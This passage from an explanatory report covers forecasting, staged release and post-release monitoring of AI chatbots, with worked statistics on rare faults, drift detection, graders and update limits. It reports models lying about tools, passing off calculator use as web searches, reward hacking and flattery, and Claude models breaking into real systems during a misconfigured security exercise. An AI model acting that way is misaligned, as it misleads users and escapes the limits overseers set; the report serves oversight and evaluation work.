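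Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism. In those cases, it found no failures in either version, so it could not show the direction of change between them. Without those three cases, deployment simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test scores 7 out of 10. Deployment simulation still does better, but the evidence comes from very few cases.

For exact rates, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. OpenAI fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

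| Behaviour | Previous version (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A company could also assume that the new version will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change. But a company that relies on the previous rates can never predict a change, while the simulation correctly predicted that lies about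 tools would triple.

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall steeply, to 17 cases per million replies, but it more than tripled, to 352 per million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. When they applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the version in which calculator hacking first appeared, the automated audit found the behaviour. The method can therefore discover a new fault and still badly misjudge how common it will be in a later version.

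The same grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates. If it overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, that behaviour is missing from both, and the forecast looks more accurate than it is.

### Why the test environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own release. Those conversations came from the right period and users, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations then showed the effect of using old conversations.

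The test environment caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since addressed.

This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, the result comes from successive versions of the same chatbot, released within months of each other. A new tool or a new group of users could change the conversations much more. A company without conversations of its own could start with older public ones. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts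 based on recent private data.

A realistic environment is hardest to build for agents that edit files and send requests to other systems. If an unreleased model acts on live systems, it may cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions from its employees. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

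### Checking that a simulated test is really simulated

A test's assumptions about its own setting can also be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's audits before release had not adequately modelled situations where the instructions described a simulation but much of the evidence pointed to the real internet.

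Testers can write down their assumptions about the test environment and check them, as designers do for the product. For example, before an exercise starts, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. If the attempt succeeds, the exercise should not begin. The team can repeat the check whenever anyone, including an outside contractor, changes the environment.

### What one regenerated reply cannot show

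Deployment simulation normally produces only one new reply per conversation. The user wrote the earlier messages while talking to the old model and never sees the new reply. In the notation of performative prediction, the company tests the new model θ on D(θ_old), the data generated under the old model, rather than on D(θ), the data that would be generated under the new one.

If a new version of a chatbot praises business plans slightly too much, a simulation can catch the first flattering reply. It can't show that the user comes back a week later for help with a resignation letter, or that other people start bringing the chatbot their plans because it is so encouraging.

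OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve its estimates. Longer simulations also need a simulated user, which brings back the problems of simulated customers who stay polite and never walk away. To learn how people adapt to a new model, a company eventually has to let some of them use it.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and widens access as evidence comes in. It should choose those users at random and keep them on the new version, so that it can compare them with people on the old version and see how their habits change.

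The trial also has to measure the right thing and be large enough. GPT-4o's update did well in an A/B test even though it made the model flattering. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, a trial of n conversations has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing it, as with rare abuse in a user study.

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs about 30,000 conversations. That number is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, so a fault ten times rarer needs a trial ten times larger.

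Here is how a release might proceed for a product with a million conversations a day:

| Share of users | Length of stage | Conversations | Expected cases of the fault | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 days | 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 3 days | 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10% | 1 day | 100,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% |

If the company released the version to everyone at once, it could expect about 100 cases on the first day. Releasing it in stages limits the harm only if someone notices the fault before the next stage begins, which depends partly on the alarms the company sets up.

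To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a company needs to test about 30,000 conversations. If reviewers or software recognise only half of the cases, it needs about 60,000. Williams and colleagues more cautiously assumed that their own audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if at least ten cases appeared. A 95% chance of at least ten cases requires about 157,000 conversations.

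It takes still more data to show that a known fault has become more common. Let p₁ be the old rate and p₂ the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of conversations needed from each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the required sample size per group is 7.84 × 0.0003/0.0001² ≈ 235,000. A trial large enough to find a new fault may therefore be far too small to detect that an old fault has become twice as common.

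These calculations treat every conversation as independent, but conversations with the same person tend to resemble each other. Suppose the fault affects only one user in 1,000 and appears in a tenth of that user's conversations, so that it still occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations overall. If 30,000 people have one conversation each, the trial has a 5% chance of missing the fault. If 1,000 people have 30 conversations each, the chance is about 38%, mostly because the trial may not include any affected users. For faults that depend on the user, such as encouraging a particular delusion, the number of people matters more than the number of conversations.

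A company can find rare faults with less data if it knows where to look. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, but only in those about medication, and these make up 2% of the total, its rate among them is 1 in 200. About 600 conversations about medication then give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The company can take these conversations from old logs and regenerate the replies before any user is at risk. Williams and colleagues suggest such targeted sampling for the rarest failures, with a correction afterwards to recover the overall rate. Without targeted sampling, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

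Small products get too little use to rely on numbers from a trial. The public library's chatbot receives 100 messages a day. Even if each were a separate conversation and every reader used the new version, a trial would take 300 days to reach 30,000 conversations. The library would learn more by watching 20 readers try to renew a book or find a form, and by reading what they typed when the first answer didn't help.

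## Monitoring inputs, behaviour and feedback after release

Almost no trial will find a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, but a product with a million conversations a day will produce it about once a day. Users also keep changing what they ask after the last stage of a release. To notice either, a company has to keep the right records and decide how much evidence should trigger an alert.

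### What to record

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes each completed interaction as

Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ)

where Pₜ is the prompt and its context, Rₜ is the response, and Uₜ is any feedback that follows, from the user or from other software. The company calculates a score from each interaction, such as whether the user had to correct the reply, and watches how the scores change. A system that learns from its users needs a few more entries. For the public library's chatbot, they might look like this:

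| Record | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input and context | "can i renew 3 books" | Whether the mix of requests has changed |
| Output | "Yes, until 14 May" | Whether the replies have changed |
| Feedback and its source | Thumbs-down from a week-old account | Whether a few accounts supply most of the ratings |
| Later outcome | The renewal failed | Whether the reply was right |
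| Version | Model 14, instructions 9, catalogue of 2 May | Which change caused a fault |
| Chance of choosing this output | 5% | How to correct for options the system rarely tries |

The logged version has to cover more than the model's weights. Xie points out that changes to the documents a system retrieves, its tools, or its rules for refusing requests can also change its behaviour. A log that recorded only Grok's weights would have shown no change on the night xAI added the outdated instructions.

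A company that rents its model may not know when the model changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates to AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, often arrive unannounced. A customer can watch for changes by sending the model the same test questions every week. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tried a behavioural test on two small open models that researchers had altered by known amounts. The test detected the alterations, but a single overall score would have missed them because they affected only some kinds of behaviour. Letting the models reason for a few hundred tokens before answering hid most of the change, so it makes sense to run such tests with reasoning both on and off.

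### Comparing current inputs with a reference sample

Inputs are available at once, while the right answers may take months. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain why banks rely on inputs. A bank usually counts a customer as in default after three missed payments in 12 months, so it waits a year to learn whether its predictions were right. Meanwhile, it checks whether current applicants resemble those in the data behind the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI):

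PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of each type of input and a is its actual share. By custom, analysts investigate when the index passes 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major change. When the designers expected 95% type A inputs and 5% type B but got 60% and 40%, the index is far above both levels:

| Input type | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
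| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | −0.46 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.08 | 0.73 |
| Total | | | | | 0.89 |

The index does not measure harm. In the original example, accuracy fell from 93.25% to 81%, but if the model had been right on 95% of both types, accuracy would not have changed and the index would still be 0.89. The index would be zero if the mix had stayed at 95/5 while the right answers changed, no matter how many replies were wrong.

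du Pisanie and colleagues give an example of a harmless change. Suppose a bank's model treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every applicant now has an extra enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

The customary levels also don't account for sample size. With ten equally common types of input and only 100 messages, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.09. With a million messages, by contrast, a standard significance test would give a highly significant result if type B rose from 5% to 5.1%, a change hardly anyone would care about. In the library's first 100 messages, where 78 were in English instead of the expected 90, the index is only 0.11, although the chi-square test left almost no doubt that the assumption was false. Calculating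 both is worthwhile because the test shows whether a change is real and the index measures its size.

Neither measure shows whether the model caused the change. A company can find out by continuing the random comparison from its staged release, with a small group still on the older version. If the share of conversations about business plans rises from 2% to 3% among people using the new version but stays at 2% among those using the older one, the new version probably caused the increase. If the share rises equally in both groups, the cause is more likely to be something other than the new version.

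### Tracking errors once the true outcomes arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore harmless shifts and respond only when a model's error rises by more than an amount the company chose in advance. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled data from before release, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
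2. Add the increase the company is willing to tolerate.
3. As true outcomes arrive, calculate a lower limit for the error rate in use.
4. Raise the alarm when the lower limit passes the total from step 2.

Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of 1,000 test cases, and the upper limit on its error rate is 12.5%. If the company adds a tolerance of 5 percentage points to that limit, the alarm sounds only once the company can be confident that the live error rate is above 17.5%, so a rise to 16% would probably go unreported.

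In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tracked the errors of a model trained on clean ones. Moving the digits slightly was the only distortion that consistently and seriously increased the model's errors. To a person, this is arguably the mildest distortion, so inspecting the inputs by eye would have been a poor way to tell which images would cause problems.

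The method needs true outcomes for at least some cases, and it can't track errors where outcomes are never observed, such as on rejected applicants to whom a bank never lends. When conditions change over time, the method follows the average error since release, which reacts more slowly the longer the product has been in use. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 200 days, the average takes about 67 days to pass 15%, compared with about 333 days if the jump comes after 1,000 days.

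*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the method to models that keep updating by using the errors of whichever version was live at the time. It also proposes a version of the method that uses the model's own uncertainty in place of true labels. This avoids the cost of labelling, but the monitor may miss errors that the model makes confidently.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

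A company that runs a significance test once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests each day's new data separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Pooling the data from all days so far helps only partly, because the pooled result fluctuates by chance and each check is another chance for it to cross the threshold. Ten equally spaced checks give a false-alarm rate of about 19%. According to *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015), continuous checking can more than double the false-alarm rate by the time 10,000 observations have arrived, and a false alarm is certain if checking continues indefinitely. The paper shows a dashboard from a commercial testing service for a test in which both groups of users received exactly the same version. The "chance to beat baseline" still rose above 95% at one point,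 and someone watching could have stopped the test there and declared a winner.

A company could make each check stricter. One correction that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine divides the 5% among all future checks, giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i². The thirtieth check then uses a level of about 0.003%. The overall false-alarm rate stays below 5%, but real changes take much longer to detect. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much the data overlap from one check to the next.

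### How a sequential test works

A sequential test stays valid no matter how often anyone checks the results. One way to build such a test is to treat monitoring as a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong.

Suppose a model should make errors at most 10% of the time, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 20%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After every error it multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and after every correct answer by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89. If the true error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

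0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89 = 1

so the stake has no tendency to grow. Probability theory then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can check after every answer and sound the alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of 5%. Three errors in ten answers multiply the stake by about 3.5, while one error in ten shrinks it to 0.69 of its value. If the error rate really has doubled, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 70 answers.

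This bet works badly against smaller changes. If the error rate rises only to 12%, the stake still tends to shrink, because the multipliers suit a rise to 20%. Johari and colleagues therefore average the bets for many possible sizes of change. Their test went into use on a commercial platform in 2015. (All three worked for or advised Optimizely, a company that sells such testing, though the mathematics doesn't depend on that.)

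Long quiet periods cause trouble too. After 1,000 answers at the normal error rate, the stake is so close to zero that it would need about 900 more at the doubled rate to recover and reach 20. The detector that Zhou and colleagues use solves this by placing a fresh stake of 1 at every step and adding up all the stakes:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (multiplier at step t)

The guarantee is then that, with an alarm level of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 answers. This is more useful for a product that runs for years, since some false alarms are inevitable and the staff need to know how often to expect them.

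### Sequential tests for language models

A designer who decides in advance how to categorise a chatbot's inputs and outputs may miss the change that matters. Zhou and colleagues use a detector that updates its hypothesis about what has changed as new text arrives. In one version, a language model generates yes-or-no questions, and the detector bets on those whose answers seem to be shifting.

The researchers tested the detector on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The detector soon learned to check whether a review mentioned ambiance, and it flagged the change faster than any of the realistic detectors that watched for a fixed kind of change. One of those was slow even though the researchers had written its target to describe the true change, because the sample texts they gave it represented the change poorly.

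They then applied the method to AI-drafted clinical notes from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The detector found that doctors made fewer edits after the update to restructure the drafts or cut needless content. Rheumatologists also said that the notes had improved. A drop in edits can mean that the drafts have improved, but the drop that Cursor noticed was a sign of reward hacking, and detecting a change doesn't distinguish between the two. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the question a language model proposes may only be correlated with the real cause.

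Measuring harm in text usually requires people to read it, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human judgements with many from an AI judge. Suppose the judge marks 8% of a large batch of replies as bad. On a small sample that people also read, the judge marks 9% as bad and the people mark 6%. The judge overestimates by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%. The correction works even with a poor judge, although a better one gives a more precise estimate.

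The researchers tested this on a small question-answering model, with one human label and 15 unlabelled answers per step. They began adding harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. This cut the delay from 250 steps to about 220, a useful but modest improvement. Most of the experiments allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

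All these methods need a reference period in which the system behaved normally, and some systems never have one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested ways to detect changes during long conversations. Quality declined from the first turn, so the detectors' baseline included the decline, and in one set of tests the best detector caught under 7% of the changes. Alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini also worked poorly on other models. One rule detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A team that switches models will probably need to develop new alarm rules.

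### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Companies with millions of conversations usually have software grade each one, and for rare faults even a good grader is mostly wrong when it raises a flag. Take a million conversations of which 350 are bad, about the rate at which GPT-5.4 passed off calculator use as a web search. The grader catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

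| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 315 | 35 | 350 |
| Fine | 4,998 | 994,652 | 999,650 |
| Total | 5,313 | 994,687 | 1,000,000 |

Only 315 of the 5,313 flags, or about 6%, are correct. Anyone who counted every flag as a case of the fault would estimate its rate at 15 times the true value. At two minutes per conversation, a reviewer would need 177 hours to check them all.

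The count of flags is also a poor measure of change. If bad conversations double to 700, the total rises by only 6%, from 5,313 to about 5,627. It would rise about as much if the grader's false-flag rate went from 0.5% to 0.53%, perhaps because users started writing about a new subject. A company that watches only this total could miss a doubling of bad conversations, or mistake a rise in false flags for one.

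Cutting false flags helps far more than catching the last few bad conversations. With a false-flag rate of 0.05%, the grader would produce about 500 false flags, and 39% of all its flags would be real. A company could also have a second grader check everything the first one flags. If the second grader confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false flags, about 284 real cases and 250 false ones remain, so more than half of the remaining flags are real. This assumes that the two graders make unrelated mistakes, but graders built from two prompts to the same language model will probably make many of the same ones.

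### What human readers can and cannot find

People who read a random sample of conversations can notice faults that no grader was told to look for. Meta's researchers, for example, noticed how often their chatbot was saying goodbye. This works only for common faults. If 350 in a million conversations are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 70% chance of containing no bad ones.

For rare faults, reviewers' time is better spent on flagged conversations. Reading 300 of the 5,313 would turn up about 18 real cases, enough for a rough estimate of how often the grader's flags are right. Finding out what the grader misses is much harder. In the table, 35 of the 994,687 unflagged conversations are bad, and reviewers would have to read about 85,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one. Planting known bad conversations in the stream and counting how many the grader catches takes less reading, but it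 tests only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a survey of these problems under the number NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | Some of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
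| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | True answers arrive late, cost a lot or never come |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Little research on feedback between people and AI |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
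| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nobody has settled how to measure benefits |

Other obstacles affect all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools, companies have little incentive to report incidents, and qualified staff are hard to find. Some attendees did not know what they were supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

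The evidence consists of 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and three workshops held that April and May. The workshop attendance figures (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216, but the text gives a total of over 250. Two workshops were by invitation only, and the quotations come from notes, not recordings. The document is a good guide to what worries people who do this work, but it can't show how common each problem is, and it recommends no particular method.

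Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected them. One attendee described the feedback loop between people and the AI system as something "we're not thinking about enough". Others asked how to record the ways users change their behaviour because of a system, how to use customer feedback in further training, and how to learn whether users are children or doctors without identifying them. Rao and colleagues treat the loop mainly as a way for designers to learn from comparing results before and after release, and so improve their tests. They offer no way to measure how far a model's outputs have shaped the data it later learns from. To measure that, a company needs to compare successive versions or use the randomly chosen groups already described.

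Collecting representative feedback is difficult. One attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which can make the share of negative responses misleading. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are dissatisfied, and 5% of them respond, compared with 1% of satisfied users. The company receives 50 complaints and 90 compliments, so 36% of its feedback is negative. If a redesign makes the survey less visible and half as many satisfied users respond, the negative share rises to 53%. If dissatisfaction had doubled instead, the share would have risen to 56%. To distinguish a change in response rates from a change in satisfaction, the company has to track the number of responses as well as their content, and occasionally contact a random sample of users directly.

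### Monitoring without reading private conversations

The more detail a log contains, the more harm it can do if it leaks. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that even timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user. A company can limit the risk by deleting the raw text after, say, 30 days and keeping only the scores and version numbers. But then nobody can reread the conversation behind a fault discovered six months later.

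Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A language model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar ones together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore. The system has four layers of protection:

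- The model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation.
- The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
- The model leaves private details out of the group summaries.
- Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains them.

Researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no groups with private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that can't be seen in any single conversation.

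Clio discards small groups of conversations, which limits what it can find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a fault that occurs 350 times per million conversations would appear only about 35 times in a sample of 100,000, so Clio would discard its group even if every case were alike.

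The protections matter most when summaries quote users. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted identifiable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting text that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The zero overstates the protection, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings and would not catch a description such as "the only dentist in the village".

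Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has no formal guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (2025) offers one for a similar system, based on differential privacy. Under this standard, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and a reader of the summaries can learn almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data. The guarantee holds even if a language model fails to follow its instructions, but it requires random noise, which hides small groups. Ten users in crisis could be missing from such a summary, so a company that publishes or studies only protected summaries still needs a separate detector for rare and serious harm, with tightly restricted access to the raw text.

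## Limiting what the system and its updates can do, and withdrawing it

By the time an alarm goes off, some users have usually encountered the fault. How much more harm it does depends on limits the company set earlier. A company can limit what the system writes or does, how long people interact with it, how much an update can change it, and how many people get the update, but each limit also blocks something useful.

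### Filters, permitted actions and human approval

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the filters on Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, check both the user's message and the reply for harmful content. When a classifier flags either one, Bing can withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

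A filter can stop a bad reply whether a hostile user or a faulty update caused it, but it also blocks some good replies. In a million replies, the grader in the monitoring example caught 315 of the 350 bad ones and wrongly flagged 4,998 good ones, so as a live filter it would block about 16 good replies for every bad one. That may be acceptable if people get search results instead, but not if a patient asking about an overdose gets no answer.

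If the system learns from use, the company should keep blocked replies in the training data as bad examples. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor discarded them from the training data, and a model could likewise learn to produce more blocked replies if the company leaves them out.

When a system can take actions, the company can list the permitted ones and enforce the list in separate software, so that no message can cause the model to take any others. The public library's chatbot might have access to the functions that search the catalogue and renew loans, but not to the one that cancels memberships. A user could still get it to promise a cancellation, but the membership would remain active. The drawback is that members who want to cancel have to ask a librarian.

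Human approval suits actions that are too useful to forbid and too risky to automate. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, q the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Reviewing is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Suppose 1% of proposed actions are wrong, reviewers catch 90% of those, and each review costs £0.50. If a wrong renewal costs £2 and a wrong cancellation costs £200, reviewing a renewal saves less than 2 pence on average, while reviewing a cancellation saves £1.80. But someone who approves hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them fine, may stop reading them. If reviewers catch only 20% of wrong actions, reviewing a cancellation saves £0.40, less than the review costs. Asking for approval less often can therefore prevent more mistakes.

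### Why Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023, with no limit on conversation length. A week later, Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI answers were positive. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him.

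Microsoft suggested two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, as Grok did two years later. Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for social entertainment.

On 17 February, in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure does not measure how many people the cap affected, because the cap also cut off shorter conversations that would have gone past five turns.

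Users complained, and four days later Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced the first increase. Microsoft said it had set the caps after "a handful of cases" and that its internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions. The cap therefore limited conversations to lengths that Microsoft knew more about. But the cap was well below 15 questions, so it also stopped conversations of 6 to 14 turns, for which Microsoft had reported no particular problem.

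Windows Central reported the next two increases, in *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* and *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Endicott reported the rise to 30 turns in *Bing Chat gets chattier and expands image creator support in latest update*.

| When | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 |
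| March 2023 | 10 | 120 |
| Next increase | 15 | 150 |
| June 2023 | 30 | 300 |

In January 2024, Microsoft lifted the daily cap on the free version of Copilot, Bing Chat's successor, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). That April, Microsoft removed both limits for paying business customers.

Microsoft did not publish how often bad replies occurred before and after each change, so it is unclear whether the model had improved enough to justify longer chats or whether Microsoft was mainly responding to complaints. The caps also did not change the model, and some users later found prompts that brought back the same persona. A company that wants better evidence could give a random 5% of users the longer limit first and compare their rate of bad replies with everyone else's.

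### Limiting how far an update can change the model

The simplest limit on an update is a set of tests that every new version has to pass, like those Cursor runs before each release of Composer. The company should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one, because small losses can add up. If it accepts any update that loses no more than 0.2 percentage points on a safety test, fifty updates in a row could pass and together lose 10 points. A test of 1,000 questions couldn't reliably detect the individual losses, because the measured score of a model with a true score of 90% typically varies by about 1 point by chance.

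Tests catch only the faults they cover. Another limit works during training, by penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from which training started. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the reference model's. Each reply the new model writes has one probability under the new model and another under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over these replies, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if the models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours replies that the reference model would rarely have written. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

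The ideal solution is the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for flattery, with β equal to 1/λ. We can add a question about the prime minister to the same example, where flattery starts at 20% and leads in reward by 0.05. The reference model gives the new prime minister's name 1% of the time and the old one's otherwise, and the new name, which is correct, scores 1 point higher.

| λ | Flattering replies | Right name |
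|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 99.6% |
| 0.025 | 65% | Almost 100% |

With λ at 0.5, flattery hardly increases, but 93% of the answers still give the old name. With λ at 0.1, the model learns the new name and becomes somewhat more flattering. The middle value works fairly well because the right name has a much larger lead in reward than flattery does. If a harmful reply had an equally large lead, no value of λ would prevent the model from learning it while still allowing it to learn the right name, because the penalty depends on the size of a change, not on whether it is an improvement.

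The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. If the company uses its latest version as the reference for each update, the penalty starts from zero every time. With λ at 0.1 and the same lead in reward, flattery would then rise to 29% after one update and 75% after five. If the company kept the original model as the reference, flattery would stay at 29%. A fixed reference gradually becomes outdated, so the company eventually has to replace it, preferably with a version that has passed the full set of tests.

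Averaging can also hide a large change that affects few people. Suppose a model goes from encouraging harmful behaviour 1% of the time to 99%, but only in the 2% of conversations that are with users who reward this encouragement. The KL divergence across all conversations is only about 0.09, compared with 0.47 when flattery rises from 20% to 65% everywhere. A company that monitors the average should therefore also calculate the divergence separately for conversations with people at risk.

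### Limiting how many people an update reaches

Staged release, described earlier as a way to test a new version, also limits harm. If a million people use a product every day and staff find a fault three days after a full release, users have had 3 million person-days of exposure to the faulty version. Releasing it to only 1% of users would have reduced that to 30,000.

The smaller release also makes rare faults harder to see. A fault that affects one user-day in 100,000 would cause about 30 cases in three days at full release, but in a 1% release there is a 74% chance of no cases in the same period.

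How much harm the smaller release prevents depends on the reason for the delay. Suppose a fault affects one user-day in 10,000, users report every case, and the company starts investigating after ten reports. It then needs two days to confirm the fault and withdraw the version.

| | Full release | 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the tenth report | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
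| Cases during the two-day response | 200 | 2 |
| Total cases | 210 | 12 |

The first ten cases happen in both releases, so starting small prevents only cases that would occur between the tenth report and the withdrawal. A company that could withdraw a version within minutes of the tenth report would gain much less from starting small. User-days also understate the exposure from a bot that posts in public, because thousands of people can read one reply.

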